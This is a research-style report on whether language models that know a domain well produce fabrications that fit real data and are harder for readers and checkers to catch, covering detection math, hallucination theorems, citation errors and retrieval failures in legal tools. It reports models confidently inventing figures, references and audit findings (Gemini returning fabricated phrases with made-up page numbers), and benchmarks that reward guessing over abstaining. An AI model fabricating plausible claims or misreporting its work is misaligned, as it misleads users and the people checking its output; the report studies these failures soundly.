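# Context-calibrated confabulation: does familiarity with real data make a language model's fabrications harder to catch?

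## What is context-calibrated confabulation, and how does an error's frequency differ from its detectability?

Context-calibrated confabulation is a working name for a suspected failure in which a language model makes false statements whose names, numbers and style match the real data it learned in training or received with the question. The worry is that a model with good knowledge of a field makes fewer mistakes, but readers have less reason to suspect the ones it does make.

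Suppose an analyst asks a model for a company's latest quarterly revenue. Over the previous eight quarters, revenue climbed steadily from $3.6 billion to $4.24 billion. Anyone who follows the company would question an answer of $41 billion, but hardly anyone would question $4.31 billion, because it fits the trend. The correct figure, in the company's filing, is $4.17 billion, so the plausible error hides the first fall in revenue in two years.

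Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured something close to this contrast. They planted 346 wrong figures in model-written financial summaries of company filings, then asked four other models to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings. Depending on the model, the checkers caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. Their explanation is that an altered percentage often looks impossible, whereas $71.2 billion for Boeing's cost of goods sold (the true figure was $63.1 billion) is well within the range expected for the industry. The comparison is only suggestive, because just 49 of the planted errors were percentages, and percentages differ from dollar amounts in more than plausibility.

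### Confabulation, fabrication and misattribution

Confabulation, in the broad sense, is fluent and confident model output that is false or unsupported. The US standards agency NIST defines it in much the same way in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and includes output that departs from the material the user supplied. Most papers call this hallucination, but they don't agree on what the word covers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". "Confabulation" comes from clinical medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive.

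Kim and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a confident error that the model repeats however the question is reworded. By their definition, $4.31 billion is a confabulation only if no paraphrase gets the model to answer $4.17 billion. A reader who sees only one answer cannot run that test, so the broad sense is more useful for studying what readers notice.

A fabrication is a stated fact, number or source that has no basis in any available record. Here too, the word implies no intent. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses a stricter definition for summaries, counting a sentence as fabricated if the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not support it. The first definition also covers an invented figure that contradicts the record, such as the $4.31 billion if no document contains it.

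If a document does contain the number, perhaps as a competitor's revenue or management's forecast from the spring, the error is a misattribution. A misattribution attaches a real number or source to the wrong claim, experiment, period or entity. A presence check, which looks for the number anywhere in the record, catches fabrications but misses misattributions. Catching both requires a provenance check, which tests whether the number comes from the place the claim gives for it. References can have the same two kinds of error. A phantom citation points to a work that does not exist, and a wrong-source citation points to a real work that does not support the claim.

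The term "context-calibrated confabulation" labels a hypothesis and does not appear to be established in the literature. The closest term is "scientific confabulation", which Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) use in *ReFACT* for scientific text that is fluent, plausible and fits its context but is wrong. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes "register preservation", in which a false answer keeps the vocabulary of its field. The example is an answer about Roth IRAs, a kind of US retirement account, that invents a flat 15% withdrawal tax and mandatory distributions at 65, all in ordinary financial language. People wrote those answers to questions they did not know how to answer, so humans produce this pattern too.

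A fabrication can also fit its context without sounding sensible. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find absurd phrases that researchers had planted in documents. On large batches, it reported phrases that were not there, including "telepathic squirrel" and "flying pancake". These would be ridiculous in a normal document, but they looked plausible alongside the real planted phrases.

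### Grounding, faithfulness and truth

Grounding means giving a model real material to work from, which developers can do in three ways. They can train the model on text from the domain, as with the finance models in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026). They can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for the model to answer from. Or they can let the model open files itself through software tools, as in *Orbit AI* (2026), which evaluates agents that answer a company's internal questions from workspace documents such as its security policy. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists both retrieval and further training among the standard remedies for false output.

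The three forms differ in what a checker can use to verify an answer. Training spreads the material through the model's parameters, where nobody can look up a revenue figure. Retrieval provides a passage to compare with the answer, if the system displays it. With file access, a checker can trace a figure to a particular table and row, if the agent records where it looked.

An output is faithful if the supplied documents support it, whether or not it is true. Suppose the retrieved document is an early press release giving preliminary revenue of $4.31 billion, and the company's filing gives a different figure. The answer "$4.31 billion" is then faithful but false. The opposite case appears in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), which tested advice to prospective students. Asked what an applicant needs, a model may list the two documents in its references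 and add a third that the references never mention. If the third is in fact required, the answer is correct but unfaithful. Error counts therefore depend on what answers are scored against. The press-release figure counts as an error when scored against the filing, but not when scored against the supplied documents.

### Error rate and detection rate

The error rate, r, is the share of a model's claims that are false or unsupported. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that a given checker flags, with given evidence and time. Multiplying the error rate by the share that slips through gives the undetected error rate, the share of all claims that are wrong and pass the check:

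undetected error rate = r × (1 − d)

Auditors have long used a product of this kind. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US body that oversees auditors, expresses the risk of an undetected misstatement as the product of four factors, AR = IR × CR × AP × TD. Inherent risk (IR) and control risk (CR) describe the accounts as the auditor finds them, and together they correspond to r. AP is the chance that the auditor's broad analytical procedures miss the misstatement, and TD is the chance that detailed tests miss it too. Their product corresponds to 1 − d. Under a companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), detection risk depends on how effective the auditor's procedures are and how carefully the auditor applies them, as well as on the accounts themselves.

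The same holds for d, which depends on the checker as well as the text. Singh and Pawar tested different checkers on the same 346 planted errors. Working without sources, the weakest model they tested flagged 51% of the errors, OpenAI's gpt-4o 72%, and the strongest model 87%. A simple program that compared each figure with the source material flagged 92%. Detection also depends on how the error is presented. After other models had turned the raw figures into calculations and then into narrative, gpt-4o's rate fell to 51% and the program's to 67%.

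An error can be nearly invisible to one detection method and fairly visible to another. A common automatic check asks a model the same question several times and distrusts answers that vary. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) looked at errors that do not vary, such as a model answering "baseball" three times out of three when asked the sport of a man who plays football. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. The consistency check scored between 0.34 and 0.55 on these repeated errors. This result is partly built in, because the errors were grouped by the very consistency that the check relies on. A different detector, which tracked how some models settled on their words while generating the answer, scored 0.60 to 0.79 on the same kind of error.

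### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

A detection rate alone can mislead, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal-detection theory, a framework from psychology for judging observers, addresses this by counting both hits, which are flags on real errors, and false alarms, which are flags on correct claims. The hit rate is d.

From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA one can separate how well a checker tells errors from truths and how readily the checker flags anything at all. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

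sensitivity = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. (The usual symbol for sensitivity is d′, which is unrelated to the detection rate d.) Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct claims. Sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. After a memo calling for stricter review, the reviewer flags 90% of errors and 20% of correct claims. Sensitivity is now 1.28 + 0.84, the same as before, but the criterion has moved from 0.22 to −0.22. In a batch of 100 claims with 10 errors, the reviewer now catches one more error and raises nine more false alarms.

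Research on fake news has faced this problem. An early re-analysis of games that teach people to spot misinformation concluded that players had merely become more inclined to call everything false. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a later re-analysis of 33 studies with more than 37,000 participants, which found that people did get better at telling reliable from unreliable news, with no general shift towards distrust. Studies of language models often omit this check. Singh and Pawar's comparison of models reports only hits, so the model with 87% may discern better than the others or may just flag more.

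People can also miss some confabulations while reporting others that did not occur. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) studied people who edited virtual scenes with a language model's help. Participants underestimated how often the system confabulated, yet some reported kinds of confabulation they had not encountered. Similarly, in the revenue example, a reader who judges by the trend alone will accept the false $4.31 billion and may well question the true $4.17 billion.

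### When fewer errors mean more undetected ones

Suppose an ungrounded model makes errors in 10% of its claims and a reviewer catches 80% of them. Then 2% of all claims are undetected errors. With grounding the error rate halves to 5%, but the remaining errors fit the data so well that the reviewer catches only half. Undetected errors are now 2.5% of all claims. Counts per 1,000 claims make the trade easier to see:

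| Error rate r | Detection rate d | Errors | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 5% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The break-even point follows from setting the two undetected rates equal. If r₀ and d₀ are the values before grounding and r₁ and d₁ the values after it, undetected errors rise only when

d₁ < 1 − (r₀ / r₁) × (1 − d₀)

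If the error rate is halved and d₀ is 80%, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 60%. The reader is worse off only if detection falls by more than 20 percentage points.

The threshold depends heavily on how good checking was to begin with. If a reviewer used to catch 95% of errors, halving r increases undetected errors as soon as d drops below 90%. If the reviewer caught only half, halving r cannot increase them, because even a reviewer who now misses everything lets through no more than before. The hypothesized effect is therefore most dangerous where checking was careful and nearly irrelevant where there was little checking. Once r is below 2%, undetected errors cannot exceed the original 2%, whatever happens to d.

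Someone who uses the system would find it hard to notice this. Between the first and last rows of the table, the errors that the reviewer catches drop from 80 to 25, so the tool seems three times as reliable, even though the number of mistakes that reach print has gone up by a quarter.

The formula treats all errors as equal, although some are more harmful than others. A figure that is off by 3% will often do less damage than one that is off by a factor of ten, but it can do more if it turns a decline into growth.

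### The model's familiarity and the reader's

"Familiarity with real data" can describe the model, where it affects which errors occur, or the reader, where it affects which errors look odd. A reader who has never heard of the company finds $41 billion as believable as $4.31 billion, so a better-informed model's errors are no harder for that reader to catch. A reader with the filing open catches both errors. A reader who knows the last eight quarters' figures by heart would catch $41 billion but might miss $4.31 billion, so this is the reader for whom a better-informed model can make errors harder to catch.

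Expertise can also help readers catch errors that the style does not reveal. Wang and colleagues give the example of the claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. It sounds like a textbook, and most people would miss the error, but a biologist knows that respiration breaks glucose down. A reader who knows generally how a field works may therefore catch an error that matches the field's vocabulary, but knowing a trend offers little help in catching a false number that fits it.

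### Four expectations

No known study measures both the error rate and how well people detect the errors, with and without grounding, so there is only partial evidence for choosing among four expectations.

Grounding might lower r without changing d, in which case undetected errors fall in proportion to total errors. Anyone who cites a falling error rate as proof of safety is assuming this, usually without saying so.

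It might lower both r and d. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* presents the popular version of this idea, that obvious mistakes become rarer while convincing ones go unnoticed. The closest controlled result is about model size, not grounding. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on a database of simple facts, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. For a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models made fewer errors, but automatic detectors did worse on the remaining errors as model size increased. Some of that decline may only reflect the lower error rate, because the measure rests partly on precision, the share of flags that are right, which drops when errors become rarer even if the detector is just as good.

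A lower d can also result from readers checking less carefully, even if the errors look the same. Under AS 1101, auditors need less assurance from their own tests when they judge the risk of misstatement to be low. Readers may likewise check less as a tool improves, which is why NIST warns of automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems. A study that finds people missing more errors in grounded text would have to show whether the errors were better disguised or the people were checking less carefully.

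Grounding might instead raise d, because it supplies something to check against. The gap between 72% for gpt-4o without sources and 92% for a program with them suggests this, although the checkers were different and a person, unlike a program, may tire of opening files.

Finally, it might raise r. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that accurate context made models right more often and more confident, while misleading context turned correct answers into confident errors. Training can similarly increase errors. Hron and colleagues found that a model of fixed size had a higher error rate when it was given more facts to learn without longer training.

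## Why would a model that knows the real data make errors that look right?

The way language models produce text gives a reason to expect grounding to lower both the error rate and the detection rate. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to text that people wrote.

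Suppose the text so far is "Third-quarter revenue rose by". If the training data repeated the correct figure many times, the model gives that figure most of the probability. If the figure appeared once in an obscure document, or never, the model still has to continue, and its best prediction is whatever usually follows such words. The sentence determines the form, a number and a percent sign, and what the model has learned about the company and its industry determines the likely size. A model that has learned little about business may spread its probability evenly from 0% to 25%. A model trained on thousands of filings from the industry will put nearly all of it below 15%, because growth rates in the industry are in that range. Neither model has learned the correct figure, but the second model's wrong answer will usually be a number that the company could have reported.

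*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. If a model writes this sentence unprompted, each word is a good prediction, based on the same probabilities that let a phone keyboard usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but the statement is almost certainly false. Better prediction made such false statements believable. The paper notes that older trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, had no comparable problem with hallucination because they mostly produced gibberish.

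*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this narrowing inside models. The researchers put an irrelevant sentence before a factual prompt, such as a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic before "The original language of A Secret was". Meta's open model Llama-3 answered "French" without the Honda sentence and "Japanese" with it. The second answer is wrong, but it is still a language and one associated with Honda. The researchers also read the model's provisional prediction at each layer of the network. In one example, the general word "languages" ranked first in the middle layers, "English" replaced it later, and "Japanese" ranked first only at the end.

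The team then examined 500 answers that had entered a model's top three only because of the irrelevant sentence. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right class of thing, and 71.0% did so and also picked up a recognisable feature of the irrelevant sentence. The added sentences changed 38.3% of the smaller Llama-3 model's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, so most of the effect would not have shown up in an accuracy score. Blocking information from the irrelevant sentence at two layers switched 465 of 1,000 affected answers back to ones that came from the question. The prompts were artificial, and the models had not been trained further to act as assistants. The pattern was about as common with 70 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

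### The limit for a reader who sees only the claim

Statistics puts a ceiling on how well anyone can separate true claims from false ones by looking at the claims alone. The ceiling depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the distribution of true claims, P, and the distribution of false ones, Q. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each possible claim, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

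TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If true and false claims are equally common, then

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains the same limit for detectors of AI-written text. The ideal detector attributes each item to the source that produces it more often. It errs whenever the item came from the less likely source, and no detector can eliminate these errors when both sources can produce the same items.

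In the invented example below, real growth rates always fall between 0% and 15%. When a model lacks the true figure, its guess depends on how well it knows the real data. An uninformed model picks evenly from five bands, two of which never occur in the real data. An informed model picks only from the three that do, at close to their real frequencies. A fabricated figure can fall in the correct band and still be wrong.

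| Growth rate | Real figures | Uninformed fabrications | Informed fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5–10% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 10–15% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 15–20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20–25% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

For the uninformed model, the differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. The TV is half their sum, 0.4, so the best checker is right 70% of the time. For the informed model, the only differences are 0.05 in the second band and 0.05 in the third. The TV is therefore 0.05, and the best checker is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

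For any checker, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies this related bound to software that monitors AI agents. With the uninformed model, a reader who flags every figure above 15% catches 40% of the fabrications and flags no true figures. With the informed model, any rule that catches fabrications also flags some true figures, because true figures occur in every band that the model uses. The best rule is to flag the 10–15% band, which catches 25% of the fabrications but also flags 20% of the true figures.

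This second bound holds no matter how rare errors are, which matters because most reports contain far more true claims than false ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fabricated. The reader of the uninformed model catches 20 of the 50 with no false alarms. The reader of the informed model catches 12 or 13 and raises 190 false alarms. Few people would keep checking for long with that many. If the reader gives up and flags nothing, d drops from 40% to zero. An uninformed model with an error rate of 10% leaves 6% of claims wrong and undetected. The informed model therefore helps a reader who has given up only if its error rate is below 6%, and the argument doesn't establish whether it will be.

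Real readers will usually do worse than the ceiling, since they don't know either distribution exactly. But the ceiling is higher when they see more than one figure. *Who Wrote This?* notes that additional text can't make the best possible detector worse. If an answer gives this quarter's revenue, last quarter's revenue and the growth rate, a reader can check whether the three agree. A model that filled each gap separately may have produced figures that are inconsistent with each other.

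### Why the limit vanishes when the source is open

A checker with the company's filing open can compare the number in the claim with the number in the filing. The two match exactly when the claim is true, so no pair of numbers can come from both a true claim and a false one. TV is therefore 1, and the best possible accuracy is 100%, however typical the false figure looks. *Blind to What They Can Fix* notes that the bound covers all the evidence a checker receives, including reference records. How hard an informed model's fabrications are to catch therefore depends on what evidence the reader has.

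The ceiling on detection reaches 100% only if the checker compares the claim with the right entry. If the model reports the previous quarter's 7% growth as the current figure, the claim passes a presence check because 7% appears in the source, but it fails a provenance check. The source also doesn't help a reader who skims it or never opens it.

### Why some errors are unavoidable after pretraining

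None of this explains why a model would state a figure it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala show that a good predictor has to do this for some facts. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what on a given day, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the statements it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text.

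Suppose 20% of the factual statements in the training data appear there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the factual statements in new text from the same source will be ones that the training data never contained. A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its own statements to things outside its training data. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. In symbols, with probability of at least 99%,

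hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The bound is also about as strong as it could be, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once.

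Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the same basic assumptions, a model that produces statements absent from its training data will almost certainly produce false ones, calibrated or not, and more training data alone won't remove them. The safe alternative is a model that only repeats what it has seen.

The theorem leaves out much of what people ask models to do. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in training, or about facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Growth rates fall in between, because an industry's past narrows down the next figure without fixing it. In their lunch example, a model should hallucinate less if many of the people eat predictably, since it can learn their habits. Learning an industry's growth patterns should likewise reduce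 errors, while making the remaining wrong values more typical.

They also see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors about a document it has been given, since a system could compare each statement with the document and discard those that don't match. This is a reason to expect retrieval to reduce the error rate, at least when the system makes this comparison.

### Generating answers and judging them

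In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a more general result ties false output to a failure at telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. The model takes the test through its own probabilities. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

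error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the accepted statements' probability under the model and their probability in the real text.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate it at least that often. If the model wrongly rejects valid statements, some of the probability in real text falls on rejected items, and a calibrated model must give those items about the same total probability. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must fall on errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test.

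For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is below 1%. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the items in a test of telling right dates from wrong ones, it will give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which few readers would suspect was false, and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The university is right, but the dissertation is from 2001 and its actual title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*.

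Despite the inequality, a finished product can avoid false answers, for example by looking up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive later training because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. The same incentive applies to models with search whenever the search fails to settle the question. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence level and setting the penalty for errors to match, such as 9 points for a level of 90%.

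These theorems support very few conclusions about human readers. The inequality concerns a classifier that applies a cut-off to the model's own probabilities, and the test uses random plausible errors, whereas a reader faces the errors that the model actually produces. Kalai would recognise a wrong date for his own birthday at once, whatever the model's misclassification rate. The theory also sets a minimum for how many errors a model makes, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining errors become more convincing as the model improves. Plausibility is mostly assumed, since the main analysis considers only plausible statements, although Kalai and colleagues note that the result still holds if nonsense is possible. At most, one can infer that a reader who knows only what was in the training data will have no better basis than the model for rejecting a false statement about an arbitrary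 fact.

### Do real errors take this form?

If models fill gaps with whatever suits the context, their inventions should copy the form of the genuine material around them. The "telepathic squirrel" in *When Auditors Fabricate* is an example. The researchers planted 450 defects in 150 academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find a sample of 180. It found 50% of them when it checked papers singly, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. For the large batches, it still returned a complete table, with a page number, supposed original wording and reasoning for every phrase it had invented. For one paper that contained the planted phrase "volcano dance", it reported "disco dance". These entries had the same form as real findings, but a text search of the papers would have exposed them, as the argument about open sources predicts.

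The model had to fetch the papers through web links, so it may never have received some of the text. This possibility makes the cause of the collapse uncertain, but it also makes the case a better example of gap-filling, because a model without the text would have had little to base its answer on except the kind of answer expected.

The same study offers weaker evidence that plausible errors are harder to find. On single papers and small batches, Gemini caught 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversals of meaning, such as "robust" changed to "fragile". However, it also caught only 6 of 12 spelling mistakes, which aren't plausible. With so few items, the difference between 9 and 6 could easily be chance.

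Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, compared false answers by people and by a model more directly. For each of 212 questions, he had a correct answer, a false answer that a non-expert wrote from memory, and a false answer that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when told to make it plausible. He compared the answers using four text encoders, programs that turn passages with similar wording and subject into similar lists of numbers. With every encoder, the model's false answers were closer to the correct ones than the human false answers were. Their average similarity to the correct answers ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, against 0.72 to 0.92 for the human ones, on a scale where 1 means that the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

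However, the model's false answers were not clearly harder to detect than the human's. Marín's test counted how often the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one did. It picked out the false answer in 73–76% of cases for the model and 69–78% for the human, where guessing would give 50%. At least for this method, a false answer can evidently be close to the truth without being hard to tell from it.

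The kind of error mattered more. The test identified 56.9% of the human-written false answers in fields where answers follow a fixed template, such as technical specifications, compared with 87.8% in fields that call for an explanation of how something works. One false answer said that GROUP BY, a command in the database language SQL, splits a query across machines, when it gathers rows that share a value. The sentence has the same structure and database vocabulary as a correct one. A false account of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, by contrast, used words that don't belong because it described protein folding instead. A wrong growth rate in an ordinary earnings sentence is an even clearer example of a fixed template with one wrong entry.

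This evidence has limits. One person wrote all the human answers. Claude wrote falsehoods on request, which is different from making a mistake while trying to answer. Encoders also respond to wording, and no readers took part.

### References that are partly remembered

A model that has learned only part of a record can get some details right and others wrong, as happens with citations. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong.

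Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough stand-in for how often it appeared in the training data. Among references to real papers, similarity to the true record rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Based on a fitted curve, the shift from piecing references together to recalling them came at about 90 citations. Near-verbatim recall began at around 1,248, but that figure is only the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references, and some references to papers with far more citations were still wrong.

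The 68 partly wrong references are the most informative about familiarity. Niimi checked seven fields in each, including title, first author, journal and pages, and found that the number of correct fields rose with the citation count (a rank correlation of 0.67). GPT-4.1 made fewer errors about well-known papers, and the errors it did make were surrounded by more correct details. Context-calibrated confabulation predicts this pattern, although nobody tested whether readers found those references harder to catch.

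The accuracy of publication years, by contrast, had almost no relation to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a typical year for the topic instead of recalling the paper's own. But the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. Niimi prints four faulty references next to the true records, and all four are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. A simpler explanation for these four may be that the model copied the sample year. Under either explanation, it filled in the year from context.

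These errors also go beyond what Kalai and Vempala's theorem requires, because most papers appear in training data more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store many other facts in the same parameters. Niimi's examples fit that suggestion. GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has been cited more than 12,000 times, but it gave the wrong year and a real journal that never published the paper, with a volume and page numbers. It also added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title of an even more heavily cited paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, apparently merging the paper with surveys of the same subject.

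## Does retrieval reduce the number of errors, or change their kind?

If Kalai and Vempala are right that models need not make errors about a document they have been given, retrieval should cut errors sharply when the model receives the right document. *RAGged Edges* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2024) tested this best case by asking 56 academics to judge what OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote about their education, jobs and publications. When the model wrote from memory, the academics marked 55% of the listed items as hallucinations and 7% as accurate. When the prompt included the academic's CV, hallucinations fell to 2% and accurate items rose to 94%.

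The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Few academics are famous enough for a model to know their careers, so the gap would probably be smaller for well-known facts. The CV was already in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test the search, which is the first step that can fail in a working system.

### Where errors enter

A RAG system answers a question in two steps. In the retrieval step, software compares the question with a collection of documents, by shared words or similar meaning, and picks the passages that match best. In the generation step, the model receives the question and those passages and writes an answer.

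Sometimes retrieval doesn't supply the needed text, because the search misses it or it doesn't exist. One participant in the CV study had left the work history blank. GPT-3.5 filled it with ten jobs, from "Volunteer, Counseling Center, 2006 - 2007" to a current research post at Florida State University. It used details from the education and publication sections, so the result would have looked like an ordinary career to anyone but the participant.

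The search can also return a document that resembles the right one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tools that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A reader sees a confident definition, a real source and almost the right words. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, the tool offered a real case whose plaintiff was called Luther.

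Even when retrieval finds the right document, the model may ignore it. The researchers got an answer from Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, stating that abortion regulations must meet the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of Roe v. Wade in its title, so a glance at the source list could have raised doubts.

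Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, blame such failures on training that rewards the right next word whether it comes from the passage or from memory. They also point out that an answer can agree with the passage without coming from it, so they built a dataset of altered passages to tell which source a model used. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to "Kiyomori", so a model that still answers "Saint Bernadette" is working from memory.

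In a subtler failure, the model follows the document but replaces a detail with something more familiar. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a source that names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe" and a model's answer that calls him "John Doe". Nothing in the answer looks wrong, and a reader would sooner suspect the correct name of being a typo.

Finally, the model can join two true statements into a false one. In one CV from Feldman and colleagues' study, the dates of each job came after a long description, right next to the following job, and GPT-3.5 paired employers with the wrong dates. The resulting career history looked orderly, and checking that each employer and date appeared in the CV would not have caught the error, because they all did.

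Better search would prevent only some of these errors. Magesh and colleagues compared the tools' false answers with the retrieved documents and judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the false answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the text, which contributed to 61% of its false answers. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them because they couldn't see exactly which passages the model received.

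### What a faithfulness score measures

The usual way to score a RAG system is to split each answer into separate claims and count those that the retrieved text supports:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9, whether the unsupported claim is a trivial detail or the figure the user asked for. The score also doesn't reflect search errors, so a perfect summary of the definition of moral turpitude scores 1.0 even though the question was about something else.

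Some scoring software is more lenient and counts a claim as faithful unless the text contradicts it, which can make the scores misleading. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) put 250 biomedical questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using five methods of retrieval and then none. The average faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the documents made the model less faithful.

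Bal and Puhan explain that the higher score is an artefact, because an answer can't contradict documents that aren't there. Under the stricter definition, the same answers would have scored zero, since no text supported them. Neither score measures how many of the answers were true.

A separate score for how directly an answer addressed the question rose from 0.287 without retrieval to between 0.658 and 0.701 with it. Part of that gain may come from fewer refusals, because the standard prompt told the model to report insufficient evidence when the documents did not contain the answer. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own answers. The study compares the same model with and without retrieval, but it can't show whether retrieval reduced the number of false statements.

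### Fewer errors or fewer answers?

A system can also lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. This matters for the legal tools, whose makers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues asked each tool 202 questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of their responses, and Westlaw's tool in 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

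But Ask Practical Law AI also refused to answer, or answered without proper sources, on 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI. When Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool did answer, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the tools were commercial products with undisclosed designs and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge. Longer answers also had more chances to contain an error, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The results are now out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests.

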